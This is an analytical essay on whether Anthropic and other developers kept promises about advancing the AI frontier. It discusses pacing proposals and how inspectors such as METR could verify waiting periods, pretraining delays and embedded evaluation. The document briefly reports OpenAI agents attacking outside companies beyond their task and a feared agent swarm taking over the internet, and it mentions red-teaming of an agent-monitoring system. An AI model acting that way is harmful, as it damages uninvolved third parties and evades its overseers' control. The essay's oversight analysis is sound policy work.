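The medians also come from very wide ranges, and the model's developers don't always accept its output. In the median run, AI makes programmers 32 times as productive by the time it can fully replace them, but the developers expect the figure to be nearer 20. Their forecasts have also moved quickly. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, had brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029. Mowshowitz disagrees with the project's latest forecast and thinks it less likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. If full automation comes that soon,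 a waiting period introduced in January will have had only a few months to build up any delay.

These results concern restraint in development and do not estimate the effect of a release. The model takes compute growth as given. If a developer stopped selling its AI models but kept its chips and staff, the model would show no delay, even though the lost revenue might eventually leave the developer with fewer of both. Conversely, a company could observe a 90-day waiting period and still sell each new AI model from the first day.

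Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, the five months that a 90-day waiting period might add would be far too little, and so would a five-month delay from never having released ChatGPT.

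## What a promise not to advance the frontier commits a developer to

Nobody has produced a document in which Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier. The people who accused it in March 2024 of breaking such a promise relied mainly on private conversations with Dario Amodei and on an impression that many people in AI safety shared. Anthropic had published something close to such a promise, but about its research rather than its products.

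### What Anthropic wrote

The nearest written statement to such a promise is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before the first public Claude. Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That reason addresses acceleration, which is the safety concern, but Anthropic gave it to explain why it withheld research and did not extend it to its products.

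On products, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. Anthropic was describing only one decision. It never stated a rule that it releases a model once others have nearly matched it, although a reader could infer one.

Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic argued for staying near the frontier. It expected some dangers to appear only in models close to human level, and some safety methods to work only on large models. It said developers had to make "every effort" to stop safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would confine the most careful researchers to systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and didn't say where the balance lay.

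Anthropic also announced that it would soon make public commitments, which became its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. That version required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, regardless of which company was ahead. Anthropic could have released the most capable model in the world without breaking the policy, provided its safeguards were good enough.

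### What Amodei told people

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had a different understanding after talking to Amodei. He believed Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It is unclear when they spoke.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best models and wait for someone else to release something better before catching up. Anthropic's first two releases fit this description. Claude 2 could take in longer texts than most rivals, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

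The two recollections support each other, but they describe different promises. Moskovitz's version allows an advance that is not meaningful, while Gwern's rules out having the best public model at all. Gwern's version does not limit what Anthropic builds and uses internally.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2023 denied that the company had ever committed not to advance the state of the art. He had tried to understand its strategy before joining and never got that impression. He heard instead that Anthropic wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. Before Claude 3, he had come across the alleged promise only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. He thought it was an honest misunderstanding that had grown as people passed it on.

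One participant in the argument suggested reconciling these accounts by supposing that, until some time in 2022, Anthropic may really have intended not to push the frontier, and that it changed its mind when ChatGPT set off a commercial race. That would explain why Gwern heard one thing in October 2022 and a recruit heard another the next year. A company may change an intention without telling anyone, but if Amodei gave Moskovitz an assurance while Moskovitz was deciding whether to invest, Anthropic owed him at least notice of the change. Without a record of what Amodei said and when, outsiders cannot tell whether he gave an assurance or only stated an intention.

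*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only second-best models, and never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. The second accusation is easier to defend, because it holds even if the original impression was a mistake.

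### The dispute over Claude 3

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it claimed that the models set new industry benchmarks and described Opus, the strongest of them, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics compared these statements with what Moskovitz had understood.

Some defenders answered that Opus had barely moved the frontier, if at all. Its lead over GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is well within the margin of error. One defender added that marketing staff often write things that a company's leaders and researchers would not endorse. A critic replied that if Anthropic's own public claims don't count as evidence, nobody outside the company can hold it to a promise. The critic thought people should object, at the latest, when a company announces that it has done what it said it would not do. The advertising is poor evidence of what the model could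 do, though it is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted customers to believe.

A harder question was whether Anthropic should have corrected the impression. One commenter said staff might have spread the idea, noticed it and let it stand because it helped the company, or not known how common it was. A critic reported that an Anthropic employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. The employee who had denied any commitment had seen that colleague's words and thought they referred only to general talk about being careful. Anthropic did not clarify its position after the launch, which disappointed even the person who had excused the marketing.

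Others thought nobody should have believed the promise, since almost no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep it. One critic had expected Anthropic to break it, but pointed out that investors and early collaborators had believed it at a time when an all-out commercial race did not seem inevitable. Gwern, who had reportedly been sharing research ideas with Anthropic, expected to stop for a while because of the misunderstanding.

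In a LessWrong poll, most respondents did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Critics accepted this but said their objection was about whether Anthropic keeps its word.

The most original defence was that close competition reduces total investment. If OpenAI alone had the clearly best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors might give it $X$ billion. If several companies have comparable products, investors don't know who will win and expect lower profits. They might then give only $X/3$ billion to each of two rivals, a third less in total. On this argument, Anthropic would have made the whole field less attractive to investors by catching up with GPT-4.

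The argument is coherent, but it assumes that investors care mostly about future pricing power. They may also respond to evidence that customers will pay, and a second successful company strengthens that evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums while competing closely, although nobody knows how much a lone leader would have raised. The argument also doesn't cover how rivals use money they already have, as Google did after ChatGPT. Its author recognised that more evenly matched companies might be less likely to agree to stop, but replied that no such agreement was coming anyway. That reply was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that the largest developers have endorsed a slower pace.

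### Five versions of the promise

Much of the dispute came from wording, because "not advancing the frontier" could mean any of the five clauses below. The table applies each clause to Claude 3 Opus, Claude Mythos and a cheaper model that equals the best one on sale. It counts Mythos twice, once for its limited release in April 2026 and once for the general release in June of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

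| The developer will... | Claude 3 Opus | Claude Mythos | Cheaper model of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| never release a model that scores above all models already on sale | Broken on the ECI, kept on METR's time horizon | Probably broken in April if partners count; in June it depends on the edition of the ECI | Kept |
| never be first to a new level, with levels set every five ECI points | Kept, because GPT-4 had passed 125 | Unclear in April; kept in June, because GPT-5.5 Pro had passed 160 | Kept |
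| never lead by more than five ECI points | Kept | Unclear in April, kept in June | Kept |
| never raise the field's rate of progress | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but possibly broken |
| hold back only if its rivals do | Nothing to keep | Nothing to keep, but Anthropic waited anyway | Nothing to keep |

Whether a developer has broken a promise not to sell the best model can depend on the measure used. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic's June release, Fable 5, topped every major benchmark and briefly made the company the clear leader in public AI. In the ECI edition with data through June, Fable 5 is just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Both judgements are defensible, so a clause that names no measure cannot settle which one counts.

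A promise not to be first to a new level is the same as a promise not to release the best model, unless somebody defines the levels. If levels are five points apart, a developer may sell the best model as long as a competitor has already reached the same level. Whether a release breaks the promise then depends on where each level starts. Claude 3 Opus would have broken it if a level had started at 126 instead of 125.

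Stating a maximum lead avoids that problem but has to allow for measurement error. Fable 5's 90% interval implies a standard error of about 2 points. If two models have independent errors of that size, the error in the gap between them is about 2.8. When the true lead is $L$ and the permitted lead is $m$, the chance that the measured lead exceeds the limit is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L - m}{2.8}\right)$$

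where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

| True lead | Chance of a measured breach, limit of 2 points | Chance of a measured breach, limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 24% | 4% |
| 5 points | 86% | 50% |
| 10 points | over 99% | 96% |

With a limit of two points, a developer that kept its promise would appear to break it about a quarter of the time. A limit of five points mostly avoids this, but it allows a lead equal to more than four months of progress at the recent rate, about as long as Anthropic held Mythos back.

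All three of these clauses also allow a lot of acceleration. A developer could release a cheaper model of equal strength without breaking any of them, and other researchers could then do more with the same budget. A company that makes such a promise alone also depends on its competitors to move the frontier first. If every company promised never to release the best model, the public frontier would stop advancing.

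### Rivals' unreleased models

A developer can compare its model with those on sale, but not with models its competitors have finished but not released. During the seven months that OpenAI held GPT-4 back, the best public models were probably about seven ECI points weaker than it. If another company had promised not to exceed the frontier, meaning the best model in existence, and had launched a model almost as good as GPT-4 in late 2022, it would have kept its promise without knowing it, even though the launch would have transformed the market.

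The clauses about having the best model, reaching new levels and leading by a margin constrain a developer only if "frontier" means the public frontier. If the term includes unreleased models, a developer can defend nearly any launch by guessing that a competitor has something better.

A promise never to raise the field's rate of progress is unworkable however one defines the frontier. How much a launch accelerates progress depends on what competitors had nearly ready, which the developer cannot know. The developer's own research also counts towards the field's rate, so Anthropic could break this promise by using Claude to improve Claude, even if it never sold another model.

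A promise to hold back only if rivals do also requires knowing what rivals have built but not released. A competitor that releases nothing may be delaying a finished model or may have nothing ready, and outsiders can't tell which. If every company waits for the others to hold back first, none of them slows down, even though none has broken its promise. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 call for a slowdown, which applied only if every rival slowed too.

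### What other developers have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Most such promises don't include both a probability and a time limit. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would decide whether a competitor such as Anthropic or Google counts as value-aligned, so it could keep competing indefinitely by finding that none does.

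In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told CNBC that it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the frontier. That October a new agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, and in November Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence. Microsoft hadn't broken a promise, because it had described staying behind as a way to save money and had never said how long it would do so.

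Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more formal, but the company has still changed it in ways that many readers missed. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not fully met this commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. By then, the policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history didn't highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

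Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further, narrowing its promise to delay models that could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards were inadequate. The company now holds back only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quotes the wording from Axios. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

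Anthropic could apply its 2023 policy by testing its own model, which was a great advantage over a promise about the frontier. The new exception brings back the problem of unreleased models, because Anthropic has to judge how far behind its competitors are. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop racing when a trustworthy competitor gets close to the goal, but the exception ends Anthropic's duty to wait when a competitor gets close.

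The exception is also nearly the opposite of what Gwern remembered, as is a comment from Anthropic in autumn 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the comment in a list of criticisms, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

### The two essays on pacing

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

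Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

The essay described three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators. Limits on the pace itself would come first from coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then from agreements with authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination among companies needs government support for legal reasons. Anthropic's position on speed in September was therefore close to holding back only if its rivals did too.

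In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, not only when they sell it. Regulators could block releases, training and internal use. Under pacing, the government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

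Amodei repeated that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The promise includes no test, so Anthropic could keep it while wrongly believing that AI can be built safely.

### The terms of the November measures

This time Anthropic also restrained itself without waiting for others. Some headlines described a six-week delay to a release, but there were several separate measures:

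| Measure | What Anthropic puts off | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The first stage of training its next flagship model, from November to January | Smaller-scale internal research | After at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for capability research | Safety and security work, once Anthropic has approved the model for internal use | 14 days after training |
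| Pause in general release | Selling some new frontier models to everyone | Sales of existing models | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough |

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes Amodei on a fourth restriction. Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. He described such delays as costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had still released new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

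Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, so the transfers could outlast the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to pretraining a new base model.

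The waiting period is the most precise of these measures. For the first 14 days after training, Anthropic will not apply any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

This wording leaves open whose frontier Anthropic means. Anthropic can apply the rule if the frontier is the best model it has built itself, but if it is the best model anywhere, the company again has to guess what its competitors have. The wording also leaves open when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after they have started to use it, so a wait that starts with an early version could be over before the finished one exists.

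The last difficulty is the exemption for safety work. In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into capabilities, alignment science, and a middle group called "alignment capabilities", which covered new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and reliable. It put reinforcement learning from human feedback in this middle group and acknowledged that such methods are often economically valuable. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic could classify similar work as safety research and start at once, or as capability research and wait.

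The legal waiting period that Amodei wants would be longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. But the proposal, as quoted by Lifland, covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it. Anthropic's voluntary rule covers any advance, however small.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop the waiting period next month without breaking its word. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September proposal to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when in his view the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

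Even so, the waiting period is better aimed than the "second-best" promise people remembered from 2022. It restricts only the use of new models in research, whereas that promise would have restricted only Anthropic's sales.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would cap the level of capability, not the speed of reaching it.

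### A clause that a developer could break

A usable promise has to rely on facts that the developer can know on the day it acts. One way to avoid guessing about competitors' unreleased models is to compare a new model with the public record of a year earlier:

> Until 31 December 2028, we will not release any model that scores more than 10 points above the previous year's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That record is the highest score of any model that a developer had put on general sale by the date one year before our release. Before we release a new model, we will have Epoch AI score it on the index's latest published scale. We will not use a model above the limit for research on making later models more capable. We may give up to 50 organisations access to such a model for defensive security work, and our staff may use it for safety projects that we list publicly in advance. We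 will announce any change to these terms at least 90 days before it takes effect.

If $R(t)$ is the public record in year $t$, the highest permitted score is

$$S_{\max}(t) = R(t - 1) + 10$$

Suppose one developer adopts this clause while its competitors keep raising the record by 14 points a year. The developer's limit is four points below the current record, so it stays about 15 weeks behind. If every developer adopts the clause, the record can rise by at most 10 points a year instead of 14. The clause would also cover a cheaper model that only matched the current record, whenever the record had risen by more than 10 points in a year.

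Claude 3 Opus would probably have met these terms. The best public model a year earlier was roughly at the level of GPT-3.5, which scores 118.6, so the limit would have been about 129. Opus scores 126.9. Fable 5 would have broken the terms. The record in June 2025 was below 150, which puts the limit below 160, and Fable 5 scores at least 161 in either edition of the index. Anthropic would have had to delay its release until mid-November 2026 at the latest, a year after Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4. The same terms would have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

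The limit moves in jumps because the records that set it do. It would have risen from about 129 to about 136 on the first anniversary of GPT-4's release, ten days after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Averaging the records over several months would smooth out these jumps but would be harder to explain. The scores would still have measurement error, so a developer that wanted to be sure of keeping its promise would have to aim a few points below the limit.

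A record should count even if the model later leaves the market, because a developer can stop selling a model for reasons unrelated to its capability. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had to disable it and Mythos 5 for all customers because the White House had barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign-born staff.

The list of exempt safety projects prevents the developer from deciding after the fact which work was about safety. On the end date, the developer can renew the promise or openly let it lapse, and the notice period applies if it changes its mind sooner. If Anthropic did abandon an earlier intention after ChatGPT, Moskovitz and Gwern would have learned of it under a rule like this at least three months before Claude 3.

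## How outsiders could check such a promise

Outsiders can check a promise about sales fairly easily, because anyone can look up when a developer put a model on sale and how it scored on public benchmarks. Promises about research do more to slow the internal frontier, but they are much harder to check because only the developer knows when a model finished training and how its researchers then used it.

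Verification means having evidence from which someone who does not trust the developer could tell a kept promise from a broken one. Bayes' rule gives the value of a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid E)}{P(\text{broken}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{broken})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{kept})}{P(E\mid \text{broken})}$$

A chief executive's announcement that the company kept its word is weak evidence, because the head of a company that had broken its word might well announce the same thing. An inspection is stronger evidence. Suppose inspectors always clear a developer that kept its promise and wrongly clear a fifth of those that broke it. A sceptic who started at even odds should put the chance that a cleared developer kept its promise at 83%.

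### What each kind of promise leaves to observe

| Promise | What the public can see | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Not to sell a model above a stated score | Release date, benchmark scores | Unannounced sales to a few customers |
| To pause general release until misuse classifiers are good enough | Whether the model is on sale | How well the classifiers work |
| To start pretraining six weeks late | The announcement | The original schedule and the real start date |
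| To wait 14 days before using a model for capability research | Almost nothing | When training ended and who used the model for what |
| Never to raise the field's rate of progress | The trend in public scores | What would have happened otherwise, which the developer can't see either |

METR's study of Anthropic dated the end of training for unreleased models only to within a month or two, according to The Indian Express, which is too imprecise to check a 14-day rule. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's own risk reports cover events up to a month before publication, and the August one stopped at 15 July. A waiting period could therefore begin and end before the next report mentioned the model.

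### The 14-day wait

An inspector would need several records to check that Anthropic had waited. A developer would normally keep most of them for debugging and tracking costs.

| Record | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training log | When the weights last changed |
| Fingerprint of the finished weights | Whether the model in use is the one that has waited 14 days |
| Permission settings | Which staff and automated agents could reach the model |
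| Request log | Who used the model, when and for which project |
| History of code and training data | Whether the model's output went into a later model |

The fingerprint lets inspectors detect whether a developer has started the clock early and then kept adjusting the model. A standard program can reduce a file of any size to a short string called a hash. Changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Suppose Anthropic gives inspectors a model's hash on 6 January, and on 20 January they find its researchers using a model with the same hash. That model must be at least 14 days old, because nobody can compute the hash of weights that do not exist yet. The match also shows that Anthropic has not adjusted the model since 6 January. The inspectors would have to compute the second hash themselves, on the model that is running.

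METR is the obvious candidate to read these records. Six of its employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. The last exclusion could be a serious problem. If a researcher broke the promise by asking a new model to improve the next model's architecture, METR might not be allowed to read the request. METR could still see from the log that someone on a research team made a long request on day five, and ask why.

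Six people also cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will spend most of their time just keeping up, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about auditing a whole company, but inspectors can check a single rule by sampling. If a share $f$ of work sessions break the rule, and an inspector who reads such a session recognises it with probability $d$, the chance of catching at least one breach in $n$ randomly chosen sessions is

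$$1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

If 1% of sessions break the rule, inspectors who sample 300 sessions have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach if they recognise every breach they see, and a 78% chance if they recognise half. If only one session in a thousand breaks the rule and they recognise half, the chance falls to 14%. Sampling would therefore catch routine use but probably miss rare use, such as a single night in which the model redesigns a training method. It would be safer to block capability researchers' accounts from the new model for 14 days and have METR examine every exception.

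### Telling capability research from safety research

The rule depends on the aim of the research, and many projects have more than one aim. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes two projects that Anthropic counts as safety or security work. The company is improving its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which models practise) and its pretraining data so that models are better aligned. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, which should be more secure. An inspector who went by the stated aims would approve both projects, but better practice tasks could also teach the next model new skills, and better software could make its training faster.

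The inspector could instead count any code, data or method that the new model produces during the wait as capability research if Anthropic uses it to train a later model. That would include both projects, but it would also include real safety work, such as writing examples that teach honesty. A reasonable compromise is for teams to register their safety projects before training ends, and for Anthropic to keep the results out of any later model until day 15, since a two-week delay does little harm.

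### Keeping the rule without slowing down

Anthropic could follow the rule and still delay very little. The 14 days start when training ends, so the rule as reported would not stop researchers from using a nearly finished version before then. Extending the ban to every version of the model would prevent this.

Anthropic also decides whether a model advances the frontier, and the answer can depend on the test. Its unreleased Model 2 was only slightly ahead of a public model on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic judged models by a general index, it might exempt one that is unusually useful for research.

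The wait might also overlap with checks that Anthropic would have made anyway. If approving a new model for internal use already takes ten days, the rule adds only four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. METR could test whether the rule adds any delay by finding out how long capability researchers waited to use the last few models before the rule existed.

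### The six-week delay

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it had planned to start its next pretraining run in November rather than January. A company can fake a delay by claiming an earlier planned start date than it really had. Anthropic mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before the announcement, which is some evidence that this delay is genuine. An inspector could look for more evidence in documents from the summer, such as chip reservations, budgets and staffing plans.

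The January start is easier to check. Pretraining keeps a large block of chips busy for weeks, and Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so there should be few places to look. But smaller experiments continue before then, and a big enough experiment is hard to distinguish from the start of the real run. A limit on how much computation any single run can use before January would resolve this ambiguity.

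Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic should extend the delay, because it gave no measure of the progress on safety and security that it wants to see first. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain. For the next delay, Anthropic could give evaluators its schedule before deciding to change it.

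### What embedded evaluators have been promised and given

In September, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. They would have continuing access to each developer, check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

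Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a source quoted by NDTV, and settled on three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
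| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. These terms are much better than a right to test finished models, but METR is still in a weaker position than a bank supervisor because Anthropic chose it and wrote the rules.

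OpenAI made the same commitment but has shown less evidence of keeping it so far. The nearest example in METR's *Updates* is an exercise from October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. This was useful, but it tested only one system and did not provide continuing access. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

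Payment is another difficulty. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators must be independent and should not, for example, hold shares in the developer or take its money. But the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

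METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, fits that description better. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also criticised Anthropic publicly, concluding in May that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

### METR's study as a trial of deep access

METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the best available test of what outsiders can learn from inside a company. It began before the embedded-evaluator programme, under different terms. According to Mowshowitz, METR got most of the data it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

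Anthropic has already given METR some of the data that an inspector of the 14-day rule would want, such as records of spending on AI agents. If research teams spent nothing on a new model for two weeks and a great deal from day 15, for example, that would be good evidence that they had waited.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell the public little more than that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

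Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in his reply to METR, which ETV Bharat reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details behind the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

His argument is plausible, because rivals do learn from each other and often need only a hint. But redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misbehaving agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redactions were important to its conclusions. This suggests that a developer can probably be more open about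 how it controls its agents than about what makes its research fast.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the 14-day rule. METR could publish the date training ended, the number of exceptions and its verdict without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models. Readers would then have to trust only METR, rather than both METR and Anthropic.

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much research was speeding up, which outsiders could not have learned from public documents alone. Mowshowitz goes further, supporting journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report without revealing it to rivals.

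### Liability for a false prospectus

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false statement of an important fact in the document it files to register its shares, without proving that it meant to deceive them. This rule covers Anthropic's prospectus but not its essays, so the company had a strong reason to make sure that the delay it disclosed in the prospectus in October was real.

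The prospectus does not cover the 14-day rule, which Anthropic announced ten days after it closed the share sale. For most later statements, investors have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A false statement that Anthropic has kept the rule could meet that test. A promise to keep it in future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind.

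Investors are also unlikely to enforce a promise to go slowly. They sue when they lose money, and a company that secretly broke its promise might earn more. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares stood at $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. Someone who had bought at the offer price of $83 had no loss to recover, however inaccurate the prospectus was. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US share market, can act even when investors have lost nothing, but its job is to protect investors.

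### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the law covers unreleased models too. It forbids seriously misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a large developer earns. Anthropic earned that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

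SB 53 sets no limit on pace, and a developer largely chooses what goes into its framework. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 but kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect submitting one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic would have to follow the 14-day rule or publish a change if it put the rule in its SB 53 framework, but not while the rule appears only in an essay.

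Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to disclosure. If the audit covers the waiting period, an auditor could check it much as METR could. Here too, a developer could leave its most demanding promises out of the documents that auditors examine.

The White House accord of September 2026 is broader but weaker. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits. Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's proposal to require risk assessments but doubts that anyone can define a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game.

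### Accounting for research compute

Regulators could also require developers to report how they use their chips. Over any period,

$$C = S + T + X + I + U$$

where $C$ is the total computing capacity available, $S$ is what serves customers, $T$ goes to large training runs, $X$ to experiments, $I$ to the company's own use of its models, and $U$ stands idle. Auditors can check $C$ against chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills, and $S$ against customers' bills. Subtracting $S$ from $C$ then gives an upper limit on research, even if the developer hides how it divides the rest.

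This would work well for a rule such as the AI Futures Project's proposal that at least 70% of compute serve outside customers. It could also help check the pretraining delay, since a large run should show up in $T$. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google keep their own records of the chips they rent to Anthropic, although both have also invested in it.

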